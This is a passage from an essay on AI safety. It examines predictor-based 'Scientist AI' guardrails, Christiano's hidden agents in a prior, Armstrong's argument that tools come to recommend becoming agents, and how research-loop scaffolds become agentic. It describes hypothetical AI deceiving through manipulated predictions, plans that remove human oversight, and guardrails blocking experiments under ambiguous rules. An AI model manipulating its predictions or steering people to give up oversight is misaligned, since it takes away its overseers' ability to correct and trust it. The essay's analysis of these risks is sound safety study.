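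A theory with an agent in it might also predict better than the honest theory. If it assigned each new record a probability 1.01 times as high, it would overcome a 1,024-fold disadvantage after about 700 records. Christiano's beings would have a strong reason to predict well. The theory containing them is also a separate program for another universe, not the honest theory with an agent added, so counting the bits needed to add an agent doesn't show that it is longer.

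In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, the Predictor would give a high probability to the harm that agent was likely to cause, and the guardrail would become more cautious. This should work for an agent in our world, such as a hacker who has altered a laboratory's data. It works less well for Christiano's beings, because they would also control their theory's predictions about harm. The rule that future events must follow mechanisms already at work in the past excludes a law of nature that changes on a certain date, but it doesn't exclude these beings, who could wait until that date to act.

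### Tools that recommend becoming agents

Even a predictor without hidden goals could give advice that leads people to turn it into an agent, as AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose people ask a very intelligent tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most useful. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan need not include this step explicitly. It might instead have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would have the same effect.

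Some commenters on the post disagree. One argues that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop has no reason to create an agent that keeps going, just as Google Maps doesn't send a driver to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong argues that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Another commenter imagines a machine that must solve a problem as cheaply as possible. The machine sells one of its own parts because the problem doesn't require that part, even though its owner will need it tomorrow.

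Armstrong's argument is about choosing the best plan, so it applies less directly to a system that only estimates probabilities. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 40% chance of finding a drug's target within a year if scientists approve every experiment, and 60% if software runs the laboratory by itself. Even if both estimates are honest, a scaffold that always picks the plan most likely to succeed would pick the second. Bengio and colleagues accept that asking for action plans could bring back dangerous subgoals, because picking plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward.

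Designers could reduce this risk by listing the loss of human oversight among the harms that the guardrail checks for. The scaffold might then reject the second plan even though it is more likely to succeed. But the scientists could read the same two numbers and decide to give up their right of approval. Making the Predictor more honest would not stop them, because they would be following good advice about speed.

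### Whether the research loop is an agent

Like the software-repair system, a research loop that chooses and runs its own experiments is an agent even if its Predictor isn't. How much of an agent it is depends on how the scaffold uses the Predictor:

| How the next experiment is chosen | Where the goal is | How agentic the software is |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist picks one from a ranked list | In the scientist's mind | Hardly at all, though its ranking influences the choice |
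| Code runs the most informative experiment on an approved list | In a formula | Somewhat, within narrow limits |
| Code asks what an excellent scientist would do next, then does it | Partly in the question and partly in the predicted scientist | Very, if it has many possible actions |

The last design uses the Predictor to recreate an agent. An excellent scientist might also want a promotion or a rival's grant, and an accurate prediction of the scientist's behaviour would include actions that serve those aims. The scaffold would carry out those actions, even though nobody had written the aims into its code and the Predictor had no preferences about them.

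A goal written in readable code is easier to audit than one in a network's weights, and it stays the same when the system meets an unfamiliar situation. A trained system may have learned a goal that matched the intended one in every training example but differs from it elsewhere. Developers can also check that the written goal controls the loop. If they switch the code's target from MELK to CDK11, the experiments should change immediately.

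But a readable goal can be dangerous if it rewards long-range planning. Written rules can also be ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues would have the system consider every plausible meaning of a safety rule, so that it could reject an experiment even if only some of those meanings prohibit it. For example, suppose a laboratory forbids work on "dangerous" strains, and there is a 30% chance that the rule covers the strain a researcher wants to study. The system could block the experiment until somebody clarifies the rule.

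Even the safest version, with a simple formula, a short planning horizon and a limited list of experiments, relies on the Predictor's estimates. If a hidden process made one kind of experiment look less harmful than it was, the scaffold would approve more of those experiments even though its code had not changed.
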